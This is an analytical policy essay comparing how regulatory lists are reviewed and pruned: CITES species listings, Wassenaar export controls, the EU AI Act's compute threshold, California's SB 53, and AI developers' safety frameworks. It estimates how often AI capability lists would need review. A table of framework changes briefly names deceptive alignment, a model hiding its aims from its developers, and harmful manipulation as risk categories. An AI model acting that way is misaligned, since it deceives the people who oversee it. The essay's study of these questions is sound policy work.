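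Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly gave the EU more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Her criticism of the amendments is fair for Annex III, because a delay leaves every entry in place, but less so for the changes to machinery and safety components, which narrow what the Act covers.

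### The limit of 10^25 operations

The Act sets separate duties for the most advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold.

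The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as amended in July 2026, still gives the limit as 10^25. The Commission must change it "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, including developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Act sets no date for doing so, and the yearly assessment covers the list of uses but not this article, even though the limit ages fastest and most of the listed uses will probably age slowly.

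Pressure to raise the limit began before the duties took effect. In July 2025, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models published a statement with the final text, which accompanies the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote that they had assumed about 5 to 15 companies would be covered, and warned that the limit had suited a handful of models when the Act passed but might soon cover hundreds. That month Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher limit to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief governments in September on plans to update it. The German parliament's lobbying register includes a submission, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, proposing a limit of 10^26.

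By the following spring, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the limit within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The July amendments rewrote dozens of provisions but did not change the limit. A veto can't explain the delay, because the Commission can act without a unanimous vote. Still, two years without an increase is not unusual for a performance limit. The United States left its main limit on computer exports unchanged for three and a half years in the 1990s.

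### How a fixed compute limit ages

The research group Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. Its list seems to stop around the middle of 2025. It includes OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and xAI's Grok-3, released in early 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26, or 46 times the Act's threshold. Only a few models had crossed that threshold when lawmakers were negotiating the Act, but by early 2025 the largest training runs were far above it.

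*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will pass such limits by the end of 2028. The 90% confidence intervals are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP. The forecast number of models added grows each year, so a limit that looks slightly too low now will soon look much too low.

They also consider a limit that moves with the technology and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. The median forecast for the number of models it would cover stays between 14 and 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. The idea resembles the relative limit that an American panel suggested for supercomputers in 1991.

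The table shows these forecasts alongside the 25 models on Epoch AI's list that have a numerical estimate. The other eight, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate.

| Limit | Models covered, about mid-2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | 103–306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 45–148 by the end of 2028 |
| One tenth of the largest run (4.6 × 10^25 in mid-2025) | 6 | 14–16 a year, 2025–2028 |

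A single increase in the limit would not help for long. Raising it tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26, cuts the number of models forecast to exceed it in 2028 by only a little over half. Even the low end of the forecast has more models above 10^26 by then than Epoch AI found above 10^25 in mid-2025. Epoch AI's projections also imply that regulators will have to keep raising a compute limit or prepare to deal with many models.

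How much this matters depends on whether one counts companies or models. The code's drafters worried about the number of companies, but these forecasts count models, and one company can train many. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from about 12 developers, still within the drafters' expected range of 5 to 15, though some of those developers may not sell in Europe. The burden on each company may grow faster than the number of companies.

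A moving limit has drawbacks too. A company planning a training run would not know whether its model would be covered, because a rival might finish a larger one first. Models would also stop being covered as the frontier advanced, even though they were no less capable. In mid-2025, for instance, the limit would have excluded GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, both trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Dropping such models suits a law aimed at the most advanced models of the day, but it would suit a treaty on dangerous capabilities much less well, since a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after a larger one appears.

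### Raising or lowering the limit

Technical progress can be a reason to lower the limit for AI models as well as to raise it, whereas the argument over ordinary computers was nearly always about how far to raise it. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, so a model below the 10^25 limit today may be able to do what only a model above it could do in 2023. In 2025 the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted a statement that large numbers of models had probably passed the limit, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities were possible with less computation.

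Article 51 covers both trends but does not specify which should take priority. A regulator should raise the limit to cover only the leading models, but may have to lower it, and accept a longer list, to cover every model above a certain level of danger. The speaker quoted by Pinsent Masons suggested adding capability tests, which Article 51 allows. The drafting chairs also suggested capability-based limits and a quick way for companies to contest the presumption that their models pose systemic risk.

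Compute is also hard to measure from outside. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the Commission's research centre, describes how to estimate it from the hardware used or the size of the model, and discusses the difficulty of verifying what developers declare. When developers disclose too little for either method, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. In its checks, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It puts Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, at 1.6 × 10^25. With an error of up to that size, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.5 × 10^25, which is a range that includes the limit. Epoch AI also could not rule out that 22 other models exceed the limit.

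The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, and the Act gives companies one route off it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* reproduces the rule that a company whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after a refusal. The company must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The wait is much shorter than in CITES, and the company that bears the burden can start the process. But each request covers only one model and does not change the limit. Few models that companies have stopped selling will come off the list this way, because nobody gains from filing the request.

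### California's yearly check of definitions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses a higher limit. According to the National Law Review, it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and places the heaviest duties on developers of these models whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. Both numbers are fixed, so the law will cover more companies as the industry grows unless the state changes them.

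The review clause in *California § 22757.14* (Counsel Stack, 2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to assess recent developments by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department then recommends whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, so that they reflect technology, scientific literature and widely accepted standards.

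The department must also consider practical criteria that the EU's removal test leaves out. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, it should look for definitions that outsiders can verify and that allow earlier and simpler decisions about who is covered. These criteria address some of the weaknesses of compute limits, but they may also conflict. A compute limit lets a developer know before training whether the law will apply, whereas capability tests are more informative about danger but normally need a trained model.

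The definitions in California's frontier AI law, including the numbers in them, change only if the legislature passes an amendment. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the department may offer the legislature guidance on who should be covered, but the legislature can ignore it. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, therefore overstates the law's flexibility when it describes the law as "designed to evolve".

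An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. The version summarised by LegiPlex would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, starting by January 2027. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. SB 53 kept the yearly timetable but left the decision with the legislature. Elected lawmakers should arguably decide who must obey a law, but requiring them to act adds a step, and an outdated definition can remain in place if they don't. Similarly, the CITES committees can recommend a removal that no government will propose.

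California has no result to judge yet. In August 2026, the state's register of reports owed by agencies showed nothing filed under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The reporting duty has no end date.

### The developers' own lists

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that apply once a model has them. These policies are AI capability lists in the strict sense, and each company can change its own without asking a legislature or another company. The table shows some of the main changes between October 2024 and September 2025.

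| Date | Developer | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | The ability to replicate autonomously prompts more testing, no longer stricter safeguards automatically | Downgrade |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its aims from its developers | Addition |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion | Removal |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Nuclear and radiological threats become a subject for research | Downgrade |
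| April 2025 | OpenAI | Model autonomy gives way to AI self-improvement | Redefinition |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation | Addition |

In a single revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI removed persuasion, one of its four original categories, and rewrote two others. It also published a test for inclusion, under which a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI can remove an entry that fails this test without proving that the removal is harmless. Persuasion fits the last condition badly because political manipulation usually works gradually. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules on model behaviour and on political uses of its products.

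Five months after the removal, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, having concluded that a model good at changing people's beliefs could do serious damage in the wrong hands. Two companies with similar technology had made opposite decisions about nearly the same entry, so the removal did not mean that the danger had passed. Developers also have a reason to keep their lists short, because each category requires tests and may delay a product. Since they can revise the lists quickly, they can easily remove obsolete entries, but they can just as easily remove an entry too soon.

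The EU's code of practice limits this freedom somewhat. The code is voluntary, but all three companies signed it in 2025. Under the European Commission's text, signatories must assess a specified set of risks, including harmful manipulation, whatever their own policies list. OpenAI can therefore leave persuasion out of its own framework, but it must still assess the risk of manipulation from models it sells in the EU.

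The code also requires a signatory to check whether its framework is still adequate every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works, for instance after a serious incident. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. The signatory must send the full text to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Outsiders are not guaranteed access, but the rule creates a record of the reasons for each change, whereas Wassenaar members keep their reasons confidential.

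The code's provisions on capability levels require a signatory, for most risks, to define measurable levels, including at least one that its model has not reached yet, and to estimate when it will reach the next. As models improve, the company has to add higher levels to its list, but these provisions don't require it to delete the lower ones. The chairs wanted the code itself reviewed regularly and suggested every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

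One clause in the code takes effect without any review. Signatories must protect their models against theft, except those less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is the same as for foreign availability in the Wassenaar Arrangement, since a thief gains little by stealing what is free elsewhere. But here the duty lapses when a more capable downloadable model appears, without anyone having to propose the change or win a vote.

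The exemption covers only security against theft, not the other safety duties. It also depends on a comparison that can be hard to make, because one model may be better than another at programming but worse at biology. A company that wants the exemption has an incentive to choose the comparison that suits it.

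## Why some reviews remove entries and others do not

A review is most likely to remove an entry when a government wants it removed and is ready to write the proposal. The length of the review cycle and the voting rule seem to matter less. Some evidence comes from comparing four lists, but they differ in many ways. The evidence from within CITES is better because species went through the same process with very different results.

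| | CITES Periodic Review | Wassenaar list review | US computer limit, 1996–2002 | EU list of high-risk AI uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | A schedule set after every second CoP | A member's proposal, in a yearly cycle | New products and requests from industry | A yearly duty in the AI Act |
| Who does the work | A volunteer, usually a range State | National experts | Federal agencies | European Commission |
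| Who pays | The volunteer and donors | Member governments | US government | European Commission |
| Who gains from removal | Usually nobody | Exporters | Computer makers | Companies selling listed systems |
| Voting rule | Two thirds | Consensus | President decides, then waits | Commission decides, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| If nobody acts | Entry stays | Entry stays | Limit stays | Entry stays |
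| How entries are written | Species or groups of species | Technical descriptions, often with limits | One number | Descriptions of uses |
| Removals as a share of all entries | 0.2% in 20 years (animals) | About 2% in four rounds | None, but five increases | None |
| Removals as a share of completed reviews | 17% (animals) | Unknown, because failed proposals are secret | None | None (one review) |
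| Total delay | About 40 years for the monk seal | Start unknown; usually 21 months or more from proposal to national law | No removal | No removal |

In all four cases an entry stays if nobody acts. This default probably helps explain why removals are rare everywhere, but it can't explain why the results differ.

### What became of 133 animals

The CITES figures come from the Secretariat's *Overview of species under review* (2024), which lists the species the committees have chosen since 2004. The table counts only animals, as of May 2024.

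| Result | Animals |
|---|---|
| Removed | 11 |
| Downgraded | 16 |
| Downgrade proposed, no result recorded | 1 |
| Removal or downgrade proposed and rejected | 4 |
| Moved up to Appendix I, wholly or in part | 2 |
| Reviewed and left as listed | 29 |
| Dropped because nobody volunteered or had the money | 43 |
| Stopped for other reasons | 16 |
| Still open | 11 |

The first six rows add up to 63 completed reviews, fewer than half of the animals chosen. (CITES's own totals are 62 completed and 44 dropped, because they count a Madagascan frog as dropped, although Madagascar later got it downgraded.)

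CITES removed the 11 animals from its lists in 2013. Ten were extinct, including the thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, and the other was a pheasant that biologists now regard as a hybrid. CITES also removed the Caribbean monk seal in 2025.

### Frequency

Wassenaar members meet every year, while the CITES committees now choose species for review about every six years. In the four rounds with full figures, Wassenaar members deleted a total of 18 to 24 lines from a list of more than 1,000 items, or about 0.5% of the list per round. The CITES Periodic Review removed 11 of roughly 6,610 listed animal species in twenty years, or less than 0.01% a year. (The number of listed animals is from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025).) Wassenaar's rate was about fifty times higher, though the comparison is rough because a line and a species are different units. If each review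 removed as much as before, reviewing six times as often would explain only a sixfold difference.

The Periodic Review became less frequent in the mid-2010s, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The Parties downgraded three reviewed animals in 2013, four in 2016, six in 2019 and three in 2022, so the longer cycle didn't noticeably reduce downgrades. Removals stopped after 2013, but probably because the Animals Committee had picked a large batch of extinct animals in 2011 and had few left.

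That batch included both the thylacine and the monk seal, which the committee chose at the same meeting in July 2011. Australia proposed deleting the thylacine, and the deletion took effect in June 2013, after 23 months. Deleting the seal took more than 14 years. The committee put off its decision on the seal until the Parties agreed in 2016 how to treat extinct species, and Mexico didn't bring the committee a review until eight years after that. The schedule can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both animals.

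Selecting entries for review more often would mostly add to the backlog of unfinished reviews. Brazil, Cuba, Colombia and South Korea took on seven of the reviews from the 2011 selection, and all seven were still open in May 2024. The EU must assess its AI lists every year, but this has not led to a removal either. Few CITES reviews have moved fast enough for the wait between selections to be the main delay, though that wait does limit how quickly an entry can be removed.

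### The voting rule

Wassenaar removes a larger share of its entries than the CITES Periodic Review does, although a single Wassenaar member can block any change and CITES needs only two thirds of the votes. The voting rule therefore can't be the main cause of the difference.

Of the 31 CITES proposals to remove or downgrade a reviewed animal that have a recorded result, the Parties adopted 27. Most of the species that dropped out of the process did so long before a vote.

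The four rejected proposals, all from 2013, concerned Asian birds: the grey junglefowl, the blood pheasant and two snowcocks. The Animals Committee had backed all four. CITES lists New Zealand as the proposer, though none of these birds lives in the wild there. By contrast, a range State, or the EU on behalf of one, proposed 26 of the 27 successful changes. The exception was France's proposal to delete the hybrid pheasant, which came from Vietnam.

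A country where a species is not native can therefore do the scientific work but has trouble getting the result adopted. The United States reviewed ten other Asian pheasants, none of which are native there, and the committee recommended keeping all ten as listed. If the committee had recommended removing them, someone in Asia would probably have had to argue for it.

The voting rule may still matter before any vote, because a government that expects a veto may not submit a proposal. According to Evans, governments considering a Wassenaar proposal ask whether a similar one has failed before, whether other countries' industries would support it and whether it is a good year to try. Because members keep failed proposals secret and nobody records abandoned ideas, the evidence could understate the effect of the consensus rule.

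### Who wants the entry gone

Exporters press for removals from the Wassenaar list, and Evans's figures suggest how much this pressure matters. The Australia Group also meets yearly and seeks consensus, but it handled between zero and fewer than a dozen proposals a year, compared with Wassenaar's 60. Wassenaar's lists are longer and cover more industries, so more companies have a reason to ask for changes.

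People do occasionally stand to gain when CITES loosens trade controls. The vicuña, a small wild relative of the llama, recovered under a trade ban. *Think Before You Act* (Cooney, Challender and colleagues, 2021), an article calling for changes to how the Parties decide on listings, reports that communities in the Andes built a successful business from the vicuña after the ban ended. Most species in the Periodic Review offer no prospect of a similar business.

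The changes that did come out of the review cluster heavily in a few countries.

| Proposed by | Removals | Downgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 8 | 8 |
| United States | 0 | 4 |
| EU states | 1 | 2 |
| Mexico | 1 | 1 |
| New Zealand | 1 | 0 |
| Madagascar | 0 | 1 |

Rich countries account for 24 of the 27 changes. Money clearly matters in some cases. Bhutan volunteered to review a langur monkey and a monitor lizard, but the committee dropped both for lack of funds. Yet nobody volunteered to review the Iriomote cat, which lives on one Japanese island, or a lizard from Spain's Balearic Islands, though Japan and Spain could surely have afforded the reviews. The committee therefore dropped the cat, and the Secretariat proposed dropping the lizard.

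In the Australian cases, officials seem to have wanted their country's part of the list to be accurate and to have had time to do the work. Profit doesn't explain these cases, since nobody was trying to export thylacines. Commercial interest also isn't always enough to get a species removed. American trappers sell bobcat furs abroad, and the United States did the bobcat review itself, but in 2011 the Animals Committee recommended keeping the species on Appendix II.

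Species that live in only one country are also easier to remove or downgrade. Of the 27 animals that the Parties removed or downgraded, 23 lived in a single country, which could review the species and propose the change without persuading a neighbour. Only ten of the 43 animals dropped from review did. The cats show how hard reviews are when several countries are involved. Following a decision by the 2004 CoP, the committee took on 39 species and subspecies of cat, most of them spread over several countries. Seven got a full review. In 2011 the Secretariat asked the Parties to complete the outstanding reviews, but nobody responded, and the next year the committee dropped 23 cats.

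Even when the committee recommends removing a species, it may stay on the list if no government takes up the recommendation. In 2012 the committee recommended deleting four more extinct animals: the Atitlán grebe, the paradise parrot, a fruit bat from Mauritius and Réunion, and a giant gecko from Mauritius. It then stopped all four reviews without a proposal, and CITES gives no reason. The committee selected the grebe again in 2017, but dropped it from the process in 2024 because no one volunteered, twelve years after scientists had endorsed its removal.

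At the other extreme, an AI developer both bears the burden of an entry and decides whether to keep it, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion from its list. Removal is more likely when the party asking for it stands to benefit, whether or not the entry is obsolete. The American computer makers, for example, supplied an overoptimistic sales forecast to support a higher limit.

### How entries are written

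Officials can loosen a performance limit by agreeing on a higher number, as the United States did five times between 1999 and 2002, but a species is usually either listed in a CITES Appendix or not.

CITES also has intermediate steps, so the contrast is not complete. *A theory of change to improve conservation outcomes through CITES* (Challender et al., 2025) reports that about 200 species have national export quotas. The Parties can also put some populations of a species on Appendix I and others on Appendix II. This has worked for the vicuña and the saltwater crocodile, but the Parties now discourage it.

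These intermediate steps may make full removal less likely by taking away the pressure for it. Evans argues that once people could link computers around the world into one large machine, the idea of controlling the hardware "was all but dead". The Wassenaar members kept what he calls a shell text, aimed at single purchases of large amounts of hardware, and shifted their focus to software. Exporters of ordinary machines had little reason to complain about the remaining text. Something similar may happen in CITES. The Parties downgraded 13 reviewed animals between 2013 and 2019. The usual six-year wait had ended for all of them by the 2025 CoP, but none was among that meeting's two removals.

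A numerical limit doesn't guarantee a change, however, as the EU's unchanged threshold for AI training compute shows.

Group listings are another obstacle to removal. CITES lists the fruit bats of the genus *Pteropus* together, so removing one species requires an exception. When the Animals Committee considered an extinct bat from Guam in 2014, its working group thought that an exception would complicate the Appendices. However, the Parties had removed an extinct Australian bat from the same genus a year earlier, so a willing government can overcome this obstacle.

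### What four cases cannot show

CITES and Wassenaar differ in who applies, who pays, how they vote, how they write entries and how fast the listed items change. With only four cases and at least as many differences between them, nobody can work out how much each difference affects removals. If Wassenaar switched to a two-thirds vote, for example, removals might double or stay the same.

The evidence from inside CITES is stronger because the rules were roughly constant, but Australia proposed 16 of the 27 changes, so the pattern may reflect one government's habits more than a general tendency. The count also leaves out plants, which make up most of the list. *Fifty years of CITES listings* (Watters and Cassey, 2026) analysed every proposal since 1975 to add new species to Appendices I and II. A similar analysis of removal proposals, including those from outside the Periodic Review, would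 be a better test. Domestic law also contains many review and expiry clauses, so another better test would be to compare pairs of rules that differ in little besides the clause.

### Do most entries still belong?

A low removal rate might mean that the entries still belong on the list, and the completed reviews give this some support. The committee left 29 of the 63 reviewed animals as listed, and two turtles moved to stricter protection, so about half of the reviews confirmed or tightened the listing. No living species came off the list. The committee recommended removing two, the grey junglefowl and the blood pheasant, but the Parties refused.

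But the same reviews led the Parties to remove or downgrade 43% of the animals. That is a high share for an up-to-date list, even though most of the species that were not extinct only moved from Appendix I to Appendix II.

The 63 animals reviewed since 2004 are less than 1% of the animal species on the list. No periodic review in that time has confirmed that the others belong there. At that pace, reviewing every listed animal would take about 2,100 years, though reviewing whole groups at once would be considerably faster.

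The 63 reviewed animals are not representative of the rest. The committee deliberately chose many extinct animals, and governments volunteered for species they could deal with easily, so the share of obsolete entries is probably higher among the reviewed animals than among all listed animals. On the other hand, the committee excludes species with recent proposals, whose listings governments dispute most. A random sample would give a much better estimate. If reviewers picked 100 listed animals at random and found no obsolete entries, the true share would very probably be below 3%.

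### Should dormant entries stay?

Some conservationists would keep entries for species that nobody trades, even extinct ones, partly because of the risk of smuggling. The working group worried that traders might ship living fruit bats under the name of the extinct Guam bat to avoid the permit rules. People in the region trade other bats of the genus, and officials have trouble telling them apart. The Secretariat later proposed closing the review with the Guam bat still on Appendix II. Under the current criteria, an extinct species should stay listed if it meets one of the precautionary conditions, and a risk to similar species can be enough.

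This argument works well for a fruit bat but poorly for the thylacine, which nobody could confuse with a living animal in trade. It supports keeping only those dormant entries whose names would be useful to smugglers.

Another concern is that trade could resume before the next CoP can restore the listing. Campaigners also distrust the motives behind some proposals. Born Free's *CITES CoP20*, an animal welfare group's account of the 2025 meeting, criticizes some governments for seeking to reduce protection so that they could trade, and cites Namibia's proposals on ivory and rhino horn. That objection is a serious one for elephants, but it hardly applies to a species that nobody wants to buy.

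Reformers such as Cooney and colleagues point out that the CITES criteria cover whether a species is in trade and under threat, but not whether listing will help it. Their example is the giraffe, which the Parties put on Appendix II in 2019 although its main threats are habitat loss, civil unrest and local hunting. Cooney and colleagues found no evidence that international trade endangers any giraffe population, and the countries that legally export giraffe products have stable or growing herds. They argue that controls that do no good take money and staff away from species in real danger.

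They also warn that controls can backfire. After CITES listed seahorses in Appendix II, the Philippines banned the trade instead of regulating it. Fishing continued, a black market grew and prices rose.

Wasted effort is a serious concern in countries whose wildlife authorities are already stretched. Challender and colleagues report that 73 countries still lacked legislation that fully met the treaty's requirements in late 2023. But an entry for an untraded species takes these authorities almost no effort. The reformers' case is therefore strong for species that people trade without endangering them, such as the giraffe, but weak for untraded species, for which writing the review may take more work than leaving them on the list for another fifty years.

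The reformers want governments to set out the likely effects of a listing before they vote on it, and to give rural communities a say. The 2025 CoP rejected a related proposal from Zimbabwe to bring livelihoods, food security and human rights into CITES procedures. Opponents, including Senegal, Kenya and the United States, considered it outside the treaty's mandate, according to Down To Earth's *CITES CoP20*.

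The Periodic Review can't settle the giraffe dispute soon either. South Africa's failed 2025 proposal to delist some populations is recent enough to exclude the giraffe from the next selection, after the 2028 CoP. If the current cycle continues and nobody makes another proposal, the committee could choose the giraffe for review after the 2034 CoP at the earliest.

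## How often a list of AI capabilities would need review

A review after 2034 may come soon enough for the giraffe, whose numbers change slowly, but AI models improve so fast that a yearly review would lag well behind them. A continuous review would also lag well behind if states then took their usual year to change national law.

### The arithmetic

METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

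At that pace, time horizons double every 3.6 months. That is 3.33 doublings in one year, 10 in three years and 20 in six years.

| Time between reviews | Growth between reviews | Growth with a year added for national law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 times | 100 times |
| 3 years (CITES CoPs) | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| 6 years (CITES Periodic Review) | 1 million times | 10 million times |

The last column shows the worst case, in which an entry becomes obsolete just after a review. It adds a year because Wassenaar decisions have recently taken about that long to reach national law.

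The table shows how little anyone could learn about the leading models at one review from a limit set at the previous one. Its larger figures aren't forecasts, though. A thousand times 27 hours is about 13 years of full-time work for one person, and a million times is more than 13,000 years, which is hardly a meaningful length for a task.

Existing procedures would also be too slow. Removing a high-risk use from the EU's list could take about two and a half years in the worst case, and time horizons would grow about 320-fold in that time. A Wassenaar entry that became obsolete just after the yearly deadline for proposals would take about 33 months to disappear from national law, even if every member agreed at once. Time horizons would grow about 570-fold over those 33 months.

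The same formula, turned around, gives the longest total delay that keeps growth within a chosen factor:

longest total delay = doubling time × log₂(allowed growth)

| Doubling time | Growth within 2 times | Growth within 4 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 months (twice today's pace) | 1.8 months | 3.6 months |
| 3.6 months (today's pace) | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 7 months (the 2019–2025 pace) | 7 months | 14 months |
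| 12 months (a much slower pace) | 12 months | 24 months |

At today's pace, changing national law alone takes longer than either delay allows. Even if a committee met every day, the legal limits would still be a factor of ten behind, because models would keep improving while parliaments and ministries updated national law. States would instead need laws that refer to the treaty's list as amended, as Israel's law did for the Wassenaar list, so that each change applied at once. A total delay of 7.2 months could then cover a review every four months, with about three months for testing, a decision and notice to companies.

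Even if progress slowed to the 2019–2025 pace (METR, 2026), states could allow only 14 months of delay and stay within a factor of four, and national lawmaking would take 12 of those months, leaving two for review. A yearly review followed by a year of national lawmaking would stay within that limit only if the doubling time rose to 12 months, more than three times what it is now.

### How far to trust the trend

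The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, and a change of that size would put yearly growth between 8-fold and 13-fold. But an error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model measured at 27 hours might really be at 12 hours or at 62.

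Officials who reviewed a limit every 3.6 months to keep growth within a factor of two would be responding to differences smaller than the possible measurement error. A factor of four is a more realistic target.

A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length. The leading models passed 30 minutes long ago, so this distorts the arithmetic above less than it would have for earlier models.

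The trend may speed up. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, apparently driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR assessed Anthropic and found that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing AI research. The 3.6-month figure may already include some of this effect, but another speed-up of the same size would halve every delay in the table.

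The strongest evidence for a slower timetable comes from workplace use of AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. The length in OpenAI's data also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If Naam is right, an entry about ordinary work could stay accurate for much longer than one about test tasks. This is only partly reassuring for a treaty about dangerous uses, because a determined attacker may choose the well-defined tasks that models do best.

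### A compute limit

No single review interval suits every entry, because entries become outdated for different reasons. A limit on training compute, for example, goes out of date as training becomes more efficient.

One proposed treaty shows how soon a list could need review. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than people. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

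Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows the size of run that would match the capability of a 10^24 run from the treaty's first year.

| Years after the treaty begins | Operations needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 4.2 | 10^22 |

After a little over four years, a run small enough to need no approval could match the largest run the treaty originally allowed. At this rate, a fixed limit becomes too loose by a factor of two in about 7.6 months and by a factor of four in about 15. A yearly review would therefore be tolerable for a compute limit if changes took effect immediately.

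The estimate predates most reasoning models, so it may be too low. If the computation needed fell ninefold a year instead of threefold, the monitored range would fail after about two years. Progress also comes in jumps that an average doesn't show. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, roughly two years' progress at the average rate. A similar discovery the week after a review would leave the limit badly wrong until the next one.

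The draft tries to slow this ageing by banning research that makes AI training more efficient. If the ban worked perfectly, the limit would hardly need review. It's safer to assume that some of this research would continue, and Scher and colleagues want medium-sized runs monitored partly so that officials notice if it does.

Repeatedly lowering the compute limit would eventually stop working. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025 and takes around a week to perform 10^22 operations. If dangerous training needed far fewer operations, inspectors would have to find very small groups of chips, and Scher and colleagues expect groups of fewer than about 100 to be difficult to find. The limit would then be obsolete in the strict sense, because enforcing it would no longer prevent anything.

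### A test score

An entry based on a test goes out of date when models become too capable for the test to measure. This can happen within months, as it did with METR's tests. On 29 January 2026, METR announced a new version with more long tasks. A little over three months later, on 8 May, it added a notice that results above 16 hours were unreliable, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Longer tasks followed in November.

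Suppose a treaty in force from January 2026 had restricted any model with a time horizon above 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, soon scored about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Nobody could have said with confidence whether the restriction applied to it. METR had few very long tasks, and in January it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

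A limit of five hours would have given a clear answer, because the whole interval lies above it. But the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.5, had also scored about five hours, so within months the entry would have gone from covering one or two models to covering most new leading ones. A low limit is easy to apply but soon stops distinguishing between models, and with a limit high enough to cover the right models, it may be impossible to measure whether a model exceeds it.

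If the treaty text named the capability and left the choice of test to technical staff, they could replace an outdated test without asking members to amend the entry. The staff would still need to check the test every few months.

### Help with weapons

Doubling times don't show when to remove an entry for models that give non-experts substantial help in making a biological weapon, because that danger increases as models improve.

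The entry could lose its purpose in other ways. Better defences might stop attackers who had the model's help, for instance if every supplier of synthetic DNA reliably screened its orders. New evidence might show that people with the model's help do no better than people with a textbook, which would mean the entry never met its criteria. The capability might also become too widespread to control.

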